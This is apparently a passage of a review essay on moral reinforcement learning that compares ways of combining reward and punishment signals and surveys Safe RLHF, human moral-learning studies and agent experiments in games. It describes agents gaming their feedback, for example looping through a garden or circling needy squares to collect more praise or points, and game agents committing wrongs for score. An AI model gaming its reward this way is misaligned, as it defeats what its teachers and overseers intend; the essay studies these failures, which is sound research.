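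Such rules are also hard to learn, because the Q-learning update fails when the agent has to rank its scores and apply limits to totals. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier methods had no guarantees and that agents using them sometimes failed to reach their goal. They propose fixes and a method that optimises the policy directly.

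In ethics, threshold deontology sounds similar, but its threshold applies to the benefit. On this view, a norm holds until breaking it would do enough good:

break the norm only if R ≥ T

With a threshold of T = 1,000, the agent will not steal to save two people but will steal to save a thousand. The rule is attractive because the agent follows norms in everyday life but can break them to prevent a catastrophe. The usual objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, since saving one more person makes a forbidden act acceptable. For a single theft that is certain to happen, the rule gives almost exactly the same verdict as a weighted sum with a weight of T.

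A constrained rule limits the average punishment instead. With a limit of 0.5, the best policy in the medicine case is to steal at random half the time, for an average of one rescue. This is hard to defend as a moral principle because the agent treats identical situations differently. The rule is more plausible for accidents, such as the road injuries a city accepts because the only way to have none is to have no traffic. An injured pedestrian can still object that the low average did not protect her.

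Engineers usually enforce the limit with a penalty multiplier λ, which the program adjusts as the agent learns. The agent maximises

R − λ(P − d)

Suppose d is 0.5 and λ starts at 1. Stealing is worthwhile, so the agent always steals. Its average punishment of 1 exceeds the limit, so the program raises λ. Once λ passes 2, the agent stops stealing, its average punishment falls to 0, and the program lowers λ again. λ ends up close to 2, where stealing and not stealing score equally. If each theft allowed ten rescues, λ would settle near 10. The designer chooses how much wrongdoing to accept, and λ then depends on how much reward the agent gains from each wrong.

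### Helpfulness and harm in language models

The best-known use of this rule is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The raters agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

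One model learned the helpfulness reward and another learned the cost of harm. The raters also considered 14 kinds of harm and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Training pushed unsafe answers' costs above 0 and safe answers' costs below 0, so human judgement set the zero point. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less, but this was hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

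After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B, the small starting model, to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. These improvements were not all due to the combination rule, because the later rounds also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. This is only moderate evidence for adjusting the weight, because they tested nothing between 2 and 5, and in theory a fixed weight close to the multiplier's final value should favour a similar balance. The practical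 advantage of adjusting the weight is that nobody has to search for a good fixed value.

A limit on average cost has a moral drawback when safe answers have negative costs. One answer with a cost of 9 and nine answers with a cost of −1 average 0, so harmless replies to nine people can offset a dangerous reply to a tenth. An agent that added the two scores with a fixed weight would judge each answer separately, so it could not offset one with another. With a limit on average cost, the designer could prevent offsetting by counting every safe answer as 0, which would also make the cost model a true punishment signal.

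Later methods change different parts of this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text, and updates the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J

where α is a learning rate and J is the amount by which the recent average cost exceeds the limit. If λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J = 0.5, the multiplier rises to about 1.05. The method also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so that at λ = 9 harm has 90 per cent of the weight and helpfulness 10 per cent.

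*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that replace the limit on the average. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a statistical guarantee of safety with high confidence. RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of costs, so it can distinguish a model whose answers all cost 0 from one that gives nine answers at −1 and one at 9. SafeDPO (2025) keeps the safety constraint but trains the model by supervised learning. LARA, the method proposed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not settled on the adjusted multiplier.

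### Making each further wrong count for more

A curved rule avoids a sharp limit by making punishment count for more as it grows. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) proposed four such rules in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. The agent applies a curve to the value x from each channel, with punishments as negative numbers, and adds the results.

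| Rule | Curve | Score for the theft |
|---|---|---|
| SEBA | −x² for punishment, x for reward | 1.00 |
| LELA | 1 + x − e^(−x) | 0.15 |
| SFELLA | 1 − e^(−x) for punishment, ln(1 + x) for reward | −0.62 |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | −0.85 |

Leaving the medicine scores 0 under all four rules, so two favour the theft and two forbid it. SEBA becomes stricter as the wrongs add up. Two thefts for four rescues score 0, and three thefts for six rescues score −3. SFELLA is much stricter, requiring five rescues to justify one theft and 595 to justify two.

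Under ELA, no number of rescues can make up for the theft, because rewards can never add up to more than 1 and the theft subtracts 1.72. The philosopher Simon Knutsson describes a similar idea, that some amount of one bad thing is worse than any amount of another. Unlike a lexicographic rule, ELA lets the ambulance drive, because a one-in-a-million risk subtracts only about a millionth of a point.

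The main moral argument for curved rules is that a good total should not hide a very bad result for one person or by one moral standard. Smith and colleagues also argue that stricter rules fail when there are dozens of objectives, because almost every action is bad by some standard, so the agent will usually do nothing.

They tested the curves in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent could reach its goal in six moves if it left doors open behind it, eight if it closed them, or ten if it went around. Leaving doors open brought a penalty, and the preferred solution was to close them. They repeated the tests with one of the two rewards multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, and report that SFELLA learned faster than an earlier threshold rule. The tests measured side effects such as open doors and dropped bottles, so they do not show how well the curves handle wrongs against people.

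Whether an act is acceptable also depends heavily on how the designer scales the scores. If the theft is scored at 0.5 instead of 1, it is acceptable under ELA in exchange for two rescues. Uncertainty about the outcome can have the same effect, because Smith and colleagues apply the curves to expected values. An option with a 40% chance of leading to the theft and both rescues has an expected punishment of 0.4 and an expected reward of 0.8. Its ELA score is 0.06, so the agent would accept it, even though it would never choose the theft if the outcome were certain.

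Curves applied to action values also don't account for past wrongs, so an agent that has stolen nine times treats the next theft as its first unless the designer adds a running total to the state. Applying the curve to each step's signal is no better, because the agent could then reduce its penalty by doing the same amount of wrong in small steps. Under SEBA, ten lies with a punishment of 0.1 each would add up to a penalty of 0.1, while a single wrong with a punishment of 1 would receive a penalty of 1.

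## How people learn and teach right and wrong through punishment and reward

People often have to learn from experience which of their actions hurt others. If they track harms and benefits separately as they learn, a machine with separate punishment and reward signals would resemble them in that respect. Someone would also need to supply these signals, often by praising and scolding the machine.

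### Money for oneself against pain for someone else

Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, tested whether people track their own gains and harm to others separately. In each round, a participant chose between two symbols. The lucrative symbol usually brought the participant more money and gave another person a painful shock. The considerate symbol usually brought less money and a painless shock. Each outcome followed its usual pattern 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Participants saw the money as an amount and the shock as a prerecorded video of someone's face. The supposed victim received no shocks during the experiment. Of the 79 online participants, 29 favoured the considerate symbol, 24 favoured the lucrative one and 26 had no clear preference.

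These choices alone cannot show whether people store one value or two. A learner that merges money and shocks into one value after every round makes practically the same choices as one that stores two values and adds them. Fornari and colleagues therefore changed the task after ten rounds. They told participants that either the money or the shocks would stop, and looked at the next choice, before anyone could learn anything new.

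Suppose a participant gives money a weight of 0.1 and shocks a weight of 0.9, and each outcome scores +1 or −1. The lucrative symbol then has an average money score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and an average shock score of −0.6. The considerate symbol has the same scores with the signs reversed.

| What the learner stores | Value of the lucrative symbol | Its value once shocks stop | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
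| One combined value | −0.48 | −0.48 | Considerate, as before |
| Two values, weighted only when choosing | −0.48 | 0.60 | Lucrative |
| Two values, weighted while learning | −0.48 | 0.06 | Close to a coin toss |

Participants with a clear preference behaved like the learner in the last row. When the outcome that mattered more to them disappeared, they chose each symbol about half the time. When the other outcome disappeared, their choices stayed the same. They had also learned more about the outcome they cared about. When asked how likely each symbol was to bring a painful shock or a high payment, the considerate group gave estimates that differed between symbols by 18 percentage points more for shocks than for money. The lucrative group's estimates differed by 9 points more for money than for shocks.

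The evidence that people store two values is stronger than the evidence about when they apply the weights. The model in the middle row fails only if people drop their weights once the conflict is gone, and Fornari and colleagues acknowledge that a version that kept the weights would predict nearly the same choices as the winning model. They also note that the task may have encouraged people to keep the outcomes separate, because it repeatedly withdrew one outcome and included separate questions about each.

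In a second experiment, 25 people did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in a network that responds to other people's pain tracked how far each shock differed from what the participant expected, regardless of whether the participant cared more about money or shocks. But in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, the response depended on that preference. The sample was too small to rule out a weak effect of preference on the pain network.

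These findings do not show that people have one channel for good and another for bad. Only the participant could receive money and only the other person could be shocked, so the split between gain and pain was also a split between self and other. In the winning model, each value can be positive or negative, since a painless shock scores +1. The model therefore tracks two goals, as a multi-objective agent does, and has no separate punishment channel.

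### Learning quickly from causing pain

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, removed the money and compared pain to oneself with pain to a stranger. They wanted to know how much people rely on *model-free* learning, such as Q-learning, which stores a value for each action without recording what the action leads to. *Model-based* learning instead builds a model of how the world works and uses it to plan.

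Each of the 36 participants made 272 choices. In each round, they first picked one of two images. The chosen image led to its usual coloured zone about 70 per cent of the time and to the other zone otherwise. There they picked one of two boxes, which either caused a shock or did not. If an image that usually leads to the blue zone leads to the yellow zone instead, and the round ends in a shock, a model-free learner avoids that image next time. A model-based learner picks it again, because it is still the best way to stay out of the yellow zone.

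People used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The scores differed because people were more likely to abandon an image after hurting the stranger than after hurting themselves, even if they had reached the zone by bad luck. There was no such difference after rounds without pain, so participants were not simply paying less attention to the stranger.

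This suggests that people learn somewhat differently from harming others, though the effect was modest. The best model of their choices also had separate learning rates for pain and its absence, as a two-channel learner might. But a learner with a single value can also have two learning rates, and the task offered no benefit to weigh against the pain.

### Whether rules come from a history of punishment

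Model-free learning might also explain why some moral judgments seem to ignore consequences. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people would accept flipping a switch to send it down a side track, where it kills one person. But about 90 per cent say it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though this also kills one person to save five.

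In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed an explanation for why people object more to pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five workers than to flipping a switch that diverts it. Crockett (2013) proposed a similar explanation in *Models of morality*. Children who push others see them cry and get into trouble, so pushing acquires a low value of its own, while flipping a switch has no such history. The stored value for pushing doesn't depend on what happens to the five workers, so the aversion remains even when pushing would do more good. People may also acquire such values by watching others or by being told what happens.

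In Crockett's version, a third system adds reflexes such as withdrawing from danger, like the Pavlovian fear in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments. The three systems' values are added together to determine the choice. Crockett uses the reflexes to explain why people think it worse to drop the man through a trapdoor to stop the trolley than to divert the trolley towards him. When people imagine a chain of events, fear makes them give less weight to a bad outcome and to whatever follows it. With the trapdoor, the five people's rescue happens only because the man dies, so it gets less weight too. If each life counts as 1 and fear halves the weights, diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, while opening the trapdoor is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2.

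Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that disliking an action is different from thinking it wrong. In her example, a man who witnesses an armed robbery in his favourite coffee shop may never want to go to a coffee shop again, but he won't think other customers are doing something wrong. Similarly, people show a physical stress response when they pretend to shoot someone with a fake gun, but they presumably don't judge the pretence immoral. Ayars suggests that to judge an action wrong, people also have to recognise that it breaks a moral rule.

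She also doubts that people's histories of punishment affect their judgments as Cushman predicts. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so on Cushman's account they should be more opposed to pushing the man. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person in such cases. Children as young as three already condemn the push, and people object just as much if someone does it with a long pole, an unfamiliar form of violence. These comparisons are indirect, since men and women differ in other ways, but they leave the theory with little direct support.

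Ayars's objection also matters for machines. If a robot's punishment channel learns from both collisions and lies, the robot will avoid both in the same way, and the stored value won't show that only the lie was wrong. The norms-and-praise formalism doesn't have this problem because the designer lists the norms.

### Learning when to follow rules

Experience can also change how people make moral decisions. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and breaking it for a greater expected benefit, and saw the outcome of each decision before the next dilemma. For one randomly chosen group, breaking the rule always turned out well and following it always turned out badly. For the other group, the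 outcomes were reversed.

In the first experiment, the share of people who chose to break the rule rose from 52 to 68 per cent in the group where breaking it worked, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the other group. Breaking the rule sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting, so participants could not do well just by learning whether to act.

Many participants seem to have learned about the strategy itself. In the second experiment, a model that learns how well rules and cost–benefit reasoning work was the best fit for about 89 per cent of the group rewarded for breaking rules, but only 28 per cent of the group rewarded for following them. For most of the rest of that group, the best fit was a model that learns whether acting or holding back works better.

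The learning also slightly affected real donations. Participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. Those who had done well by breaking rules gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group. In a third experiment, with 834 people, there was no clear average effect on donations, but there was an effect among people who had learned about strategies. In a fourth experiment, the effect among people who had learned about strategies lasted into what they thought was an unrelated study, about two hours later.

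Maier and colleagues found no sign that model-free aversions had changed. After the dilemmas in the second experiment, the two groups reacted similarly when they imagined harmless versions of violent acts, such as firing a prop gun. This suggests that participants had changed their expectations about outcomes, although 13 dilemmas may be too few to alter an aversion held since childhood.

The models that Maier and colleagues tested learn from a single judgment of how each decision turned out, not from separate channels for good and bad. Participants learned how readily a benefit justifies breaking a norm, which is closer to a combination rule. A designer usually fixes that rule in advance. A machine that learned it from outcomes could adapt to its surroundings, but a run of lucky results might also teach it that breaking norms is safe.

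### Blame and praise

People do not treat blame and praise as opposite ends of one scale. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) found that people distinguish more finely between merely thinking about an act, wanting to do it and intending to do it when they blame than when they praise. This result was robust, but they found weaker support for the idea that people blame bad behaviour more strongly than they praise good behaviour.

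*Which Matters More* attributes such differences between blame and praise to their social functions. Blame regulates behaviour, and people expect a critic to justify it. A false accusation can damage a relationship or provoke retaliation. Praise does more to build relationships, and undeserved praise seems to do little harm, so people have less reason to examine it closely.

The psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and colleagues found in 2009 that people see the duty to refrain from harm as strict and mandatory, and the duty to help as more a matter of choice. People condemned others more harshly for doing something they shouldn't than for failing to do something they should, and gave more credit for helping than for refraining from harm.

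These findings support giving the two signals different content, as the norms-and-praise formalism does. But in that formalism every broken norm carries the same penalty, while praise comes in degrees. A blame signal modelled on human judgment would need to be at least as detailed as the praise signal, and to account for what the person meant to do. The findings provide less evidence about whether a learner should keep the two signals apart, since a designer could calculate blame and praise by different rules and still add them into a single reward.

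### Praise as a message

If people supply the signals, the designer also has to know what they mean by them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The path ran up the left side and along the top of a nine-square grid, and the garden filled the other four squares. After each move, the trainer set a slider anywhere from −1 (an electric shock) to 1 (treats), with scolding at −0.5, nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5.

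Many trainers praised each correct step and punished each wrong one. This works if the dog takes praise to mean "that was right", but a dog that wants as much praise as possible can get more by never going home. It can walk up the path, cut down through the garden and return to the start, collecting four praises and two scoldings on each lap. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight home has a value of 1.72, and repeating the loop forever has a value of 2.04.

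Of the 39 trainers, 36 gave feedback that created at least one loop of this kind. Ho and colleagues had also asked the trainers whether a dog would accept certain scoldings or shocks to get certain rewards. They counted a loop through the garden only if the trainer's answers implied that the dog would want to repeat it.

The trainers also used treats and shocks as messages. In a further test, one group of 40 could give only physical rewards and punishments, and another group of 40 could give only praise and scolding. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 trainers in the first group and 35 in the second.

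Scoring praise and punishment separately does not remove the problem. An agent that adds the two scores together will follow the same loop as a scalar learner. A lexicographic agent that avoids punishment first will stay out of the garden, but if the trainer praises steps towards the house and ignores steps back, it can walk up and down the path forever. With praise of 0.5 on every other step, this walking is worth about 2.63, which is still more than going home.

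A learner can instead treat feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that starts with a set of possible target policies and updates the probability of each according to how well it explains the feedback. Suppose a teacher praises right steps 90 per cent of the time and wrong steps 10 per cent of the time. If the learner begins with even odds that a step is right, praising it once raises the odds to 9 to 1, and praising it again raises them to 81 to 1. Further praise only makes the learner more certain, so it has no reason to repeat its steps to collect more.

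### Reading human feedback as two scores

Even a learner that treats feedback as a message has to work out what it means. In the dog-training experiment, 15 of the 39 trainers mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. Praise from the first group meant a step was correct, while praise from the second meant only that it was allowed. If a designer put both kinds of praise into a reward channel, permitted acts would look praiseworthy to the learner.

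People also adjust their praise to how much the learner has already learned. In a longer experiment, 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven straight days. Their praise for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day and was 0.43 on the twelfth day. A learner that treated praise as a quantity would conclude that these steps had become less valuable. But the fading praise also made the loop less rewarding, and by then the loop's average total was no longer clearly above zero.

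Punishment can mean several things. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a review, describes experiments in which negative feedback could mean either that the robot's last action was bad or that the robot should correct it. A virtual agent learning to bake a cake had fewer failures when it responded to negative feedback by undoing its last action. A separate punishment signal would lower the value the agent assigns to the mistake, but would not by itself prompt the agent to correct it.

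People also think that what a punishment teaches depends on how the recipient understands it. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments directed at an action with punishments directed at the person. When a recipient mistook one for the other, participants predicted the recipient's future behaviour from what the recipient believed.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Reinforcement learning with human teachers* that untrained people teaching a simulated robot rewarded it more than they punished it, and also used rewards to guide what it did next. For example, someone might reward a robot for turning towards a bowl because they want it to pick the bowl up. Splitting such feedback into positive and negative signals would fill the reward channel with encouragement and leave little in the punishment channel.

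A teacher's silence causes a similar problem with the zero point. Silence means the learner was right if the teacher only punishes mistakes, but wrong if the teacher only rewards success. In either case, the punishment and reward channels would both record zero.

A designer can avoid some of this confusion by asking people two questions instead of splitting one answer. Dai and colleagues did this for language models by having raters rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For an agent that learns norms and praise, the designer could ask whether an act broke a rule and whether it deserved praise. Answering "no" to both would mean the act was neutral, which a slider left at zero cannot establish.

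## What experiments on moral tasks show

Most experiments on the moral conduct of artificial agents replace the human teacher with a program that sends a signal whenever it detects certain acts. Some of these programs send only punishments, some send only rewards, and a few send both.

### Punishing violations in a survival game

Craftax is a computer game in which the player gathers food and materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, used it to study punishment without reward. Their agents earned the game's usual points, lost 10 points for a violation and gained nothing for good conduct. Each agent trained under one of three rules:

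- No Killing forbids killing cows, bats and snails, which are easy food. The agent can grow plants instead.
- Sustainability forbids taking more than 8 units of wood in an episode.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that is more than five squares away.

Singh and colleagues enforced the rules in three ways. An episode ended at the first violation, ended at the fourth, or continued regardless. Ending the episode adds to the punishment, because the agent also loses the points it could still have earned. The same violation therefore carries a larger penalty early in an episode than near its end.

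An agent with no penalty scored 37.1 points and killed an animal in 95 per cent of No Killing episodes. Agents with the full penalty scored between 31.5 and 31.9. When the episode continued after a violation, they killed in only about 1 per cent of episodes, so obeying the rule lowered their scores by about a seventh.

A killing was worth about 2.5 points to the agent, so the size of the penalty mattered. With an ethical weight of 0.1, the penalty fell from 10 points to 1, and the agent killed in 76 per cent of episodes.

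Singh and colleagues then compared this agent with two others that scored about as many points. One used a penalty multiplier that the program adjusted to keep the average at or below half a killing per episode. The other had a limit of one killing in each episode, and learned to maximise

g × G − v

where G is the episode's game points and v is its number of killings. The factor g stays close to 1 up to the limit and falls almost to 0 beyond it. An episode with 35 game points is worth 35 with no killing, 33.9 with one and −1.9 with two.

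| Agent | Game points | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with two or more | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit on each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

All the methods offer about the same trade-off between average points and average killings, but they differ in how the killings are spread across episodes. The agent with a limit on each episode had to see its running totals to follow its rule. Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to an agent with a fixed weight, and it did no better than similar agents without them, so the difference came from the rule rather than the totals.

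They argue that researchers should judge each episode separately, because good conduct in one episode does not restore an animal killed in another. But the agent with a limit on each episode killed in more episodes than the agent with a limit on the average across episodes, and killed slightly more animals overall. The argument supports counting every killing, but it does not show that two killings in one episode are worse than one killing in each of two, because an animal killed alone is no better off than one killed in the same episode as another.

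A limit on each episode makes more sense when harms build up, as when an agent strips a forest. In the Sustainability task, the agent with such a limit committed more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for the agent with a limit on the average. The evidence from this task is weaker because one training run collapsed. The Proportional Force task provided little evidence, because even an unpunished agent almost never attacked from a distance. Singh and colleagues trained each kind of agent only three times and in only one game.

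### Avoiding harm and giving help

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used both punishments and rewards, and derived them from what people usually do. Their program compares the agent's policy with a human policy and adds one of two signals to the task reward:

- −cₙD, if the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take
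- +cₚD, if the agent is less likely than people to take an action that people usually take

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, so the signals shrink as the agent acts more like people. The weights cₙ and cₚ let the designer put more emphasis on avoiding wrongs or on doing good.

In the first test, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses one point for each step that doesn't reach it. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square, but hurts a quiet one by doing the same. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so the robot can often behave well without a detour.

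With the added signals, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people it learned from did. They wandered at random and only responded to babies next to them, whereas the robot planned a route past several.

The other two tests involved a car that overtakes slower traffic. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains half a point for driving straight. In one test, injured cats lie in the road. The signals greatly reduced the number of cats the car hit, with no significant change in its points or collisions. In the other, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions. The signals led to many more rescues, but the car scored slightly fewer points.

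Wu and Lin attribute the difference to the number of options. A car can avoid a cat by using any other lane, but only one lane leads to a person who needs help. An agent may therefore have to give up more to help than to avoid harm, which is a practical reason to let the designer weight the two signals separately. However, Wu and Lin did not test either signal alone, and they reported results for the best weights they found.

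The simulated people also made the tests easier. Wu and Lin programmed them to follow the moral rules (about 95 per cent of the time in the milk task), so the agents recovered rules already in the data. Real behaviour would cause a further problem, because the method treats whatever people almost never do as wrong. If few people would enter a burning house to save a stranger, the method would punish an agent that did.

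### Different signals that produce the same conduct

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave agents signals based on different moral theories. Two agents played the same game 10,000 times, and each used Q-learning to learn from the other's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1.

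| Agent | Signal after each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Norm-based | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Kind | +5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Equality-seeking | 1 − (difference between the players' points ÷ their sum) |

A sixth agent learned from an equal mixture of kindness and equality. Only the selfish agent counted its own points as a separate goal.

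The norm-based agent received only punishments and the kind agent only rewards, but both always cooperated, as did the utilitarian and mixed agents. A selfish opponent exploited all four in every run. The equality-seeking agent learned more slowly and was still exploiting cooperative opponents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs at the end of training.

The matching behaviour is partly a coincidence. For the kind agent, cooperating is always worth 5 more than defecting. The norm-based agent has a reason to cooperate only after its opponent has cooperated. After the opponent defects, both actions bring 0, and the agent can avoid all later punishment whichever it chooses. The penalty therefore cannot explain why the agent kept cooperating with a selfish player, which was probably due to how the program breaks ties.

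The two signals would lead to different behaviour if a designer added them to the game's own points. Defecting earns a player one extra point in a single round. The norm-based agent would incur a 5-point penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, so it would cooperate. If the other player had just defected, it would face no penalty and would gain by defecting in return. The kind agent's reward for cooperating would outweigh the extra point in both cases, so it would cooperate even with players who take advantage of it.

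The selfish agent exploited its opponents less in other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, where both players do worst if neither cooperates, a selfish or equality-seeking opponent exploited the four cooperative agents in 56 to 57 per cent of runs. So whether a moral signal leaves an agent open to exploitation depends on what the other players stand to gain.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used similar signals to train Gemma2-2b, a small language model, on the prisoner's dilemma. One version received −3 for breaking the norm against betrayal, another received the sum of both players' points, and a third received its own points together with the norm penalty. Moral training made a model unlearn a selfish strategy. The researchers also tested the models on four other games, and some of the moral strategies carried over.

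*MoralReason* (2025) describes training a language model on written dilemmas instead of games, with a reward for answers that follow a chosen moral theory. Training for deontology, the ethics of duties, raised the model's agreement with that theory from 0.207 to 0.657 on dilemmas unlike those in training. Training for utilitarianism also worked, but training for virtue ethics worked less well. These scores measure which theory a model follows when it answers questions, without the rewards for acting otherwise that an agent in a game has to resist.

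### Choosing the size of the signals

The designers of most of these agents picked reward values such as −10 and +5 by hand. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, compared hand-set values with values from scientific models. They simulated drones that dropped disaster aid, flew over wildlife or carried a defibrillator to a patient. For each task, they built five grid worlds and tested five hand-set rewards and one based on a model. They report that the model-based rewards performed better and more consistently than the hand-set ones.

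In the disaster task, the best hand-set version gave the drone 10 points for a badly affected area, 100 for reaching its destination and −1 for any other square. The model-based version predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage, and multiplied the three to estimate each square's need for aid. Rigley and colleagues subtracted the highest need on the map from every square's score to stop the drone from circling the neediest places to collect points. If the highest need was 100, a square with that need scored 0 and a square with a need of 60 scored −40.

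This shift of the zero point would move all the need scores into the punishment channel of an agent with separate reward and punishment channels, so visiting any place except the neediest would count as a harm.

Rewards and penalties can also come from human judgments. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash and must stay on course or swerve left or right. They defined one penalty proportional to the number of people injured and another of −100 for swerving into a pedestrian, but left both off by default. The agent learned mainly from two people, who compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one.

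The agent chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5 per cent of the 200 test scenarios, while a car that always swerved left would have done so in half of them. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to the raters' preference for self-sacrifice, and the agent did much better when they removed the human feedback. Two raters are too few to show what people in general prefer, but the case illustrates a weakness of asking a single question, since people may admire a sacrifice without thinking it is required.

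### Text games with moral scores

Text adventure games allow more kinds of wrongdoing than grid worlds. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) had annotators read the code of 25 such games, mark acts as good or bad, and rate how good or bad they were from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3 and theft 2. The games' own scoring is a poor way to teach morality. When experts played the games through, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

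Although the annotations cover good acts, the main experiments punished bad acts without rewarding good ones. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, labeled each possible action as immoral or not. In the main method, the agent subtracted 10 from the action value of each flagged action, which in effect ruled it out. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward after an immoral act. They repeated both tests with the annotations in place of the classifier, so that the penalty applied to exactly the acts annotated as immoral.

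| Penalty | What identified immoral acts | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| 10 off the action value | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| 0.5 off the reward | Annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| 10 off the action value | Annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Immorality is measured as the total severity of the harmful acts in an episode. The main method reduced it by 39 per cent with almost no effect on progress, though every agent completed less than 4 per cent of the games on average. The results provide little evidence about later scenes, where a player may have to do wrong to continue.

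This comparison comes close to testing whether a penalty works better merged into the reward or kept separate. The separate penalty did better, but it was also 20 times as large. With the smaller penalty, an immoral act that earned one point would still be worth half a point, so the agent had a reason to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report results for a penalty of 10 inside the reward, so the size of the penalty may account for the whole difference.

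Detection quality mattered at least as much. With the annotations, the larger penalty lowered immorality from 1.26 to 0.13. With the classifier, it lowered immorality only from 2.15 to 1.90, because a heavier penalty has no effect on acts the classifier misses.

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, is a larger collection of 134 games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of these games to compare a penalty during training with a correction afterwards. For the correction, they mixed the trained agent's action probabilities with probabilities from a classifier that favoured harmless actions:

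π = (1 − α) π_game + α π_harmless

At α = 0 the agent plays only for points, and at α = 1 the classifier makes every choice.

| Agent | Points, as a share of the maximum | Violations (random player = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.7% | 106 |
| Corrected afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Corrected afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |
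| Guided by the annotations | 13.1% | 82 |

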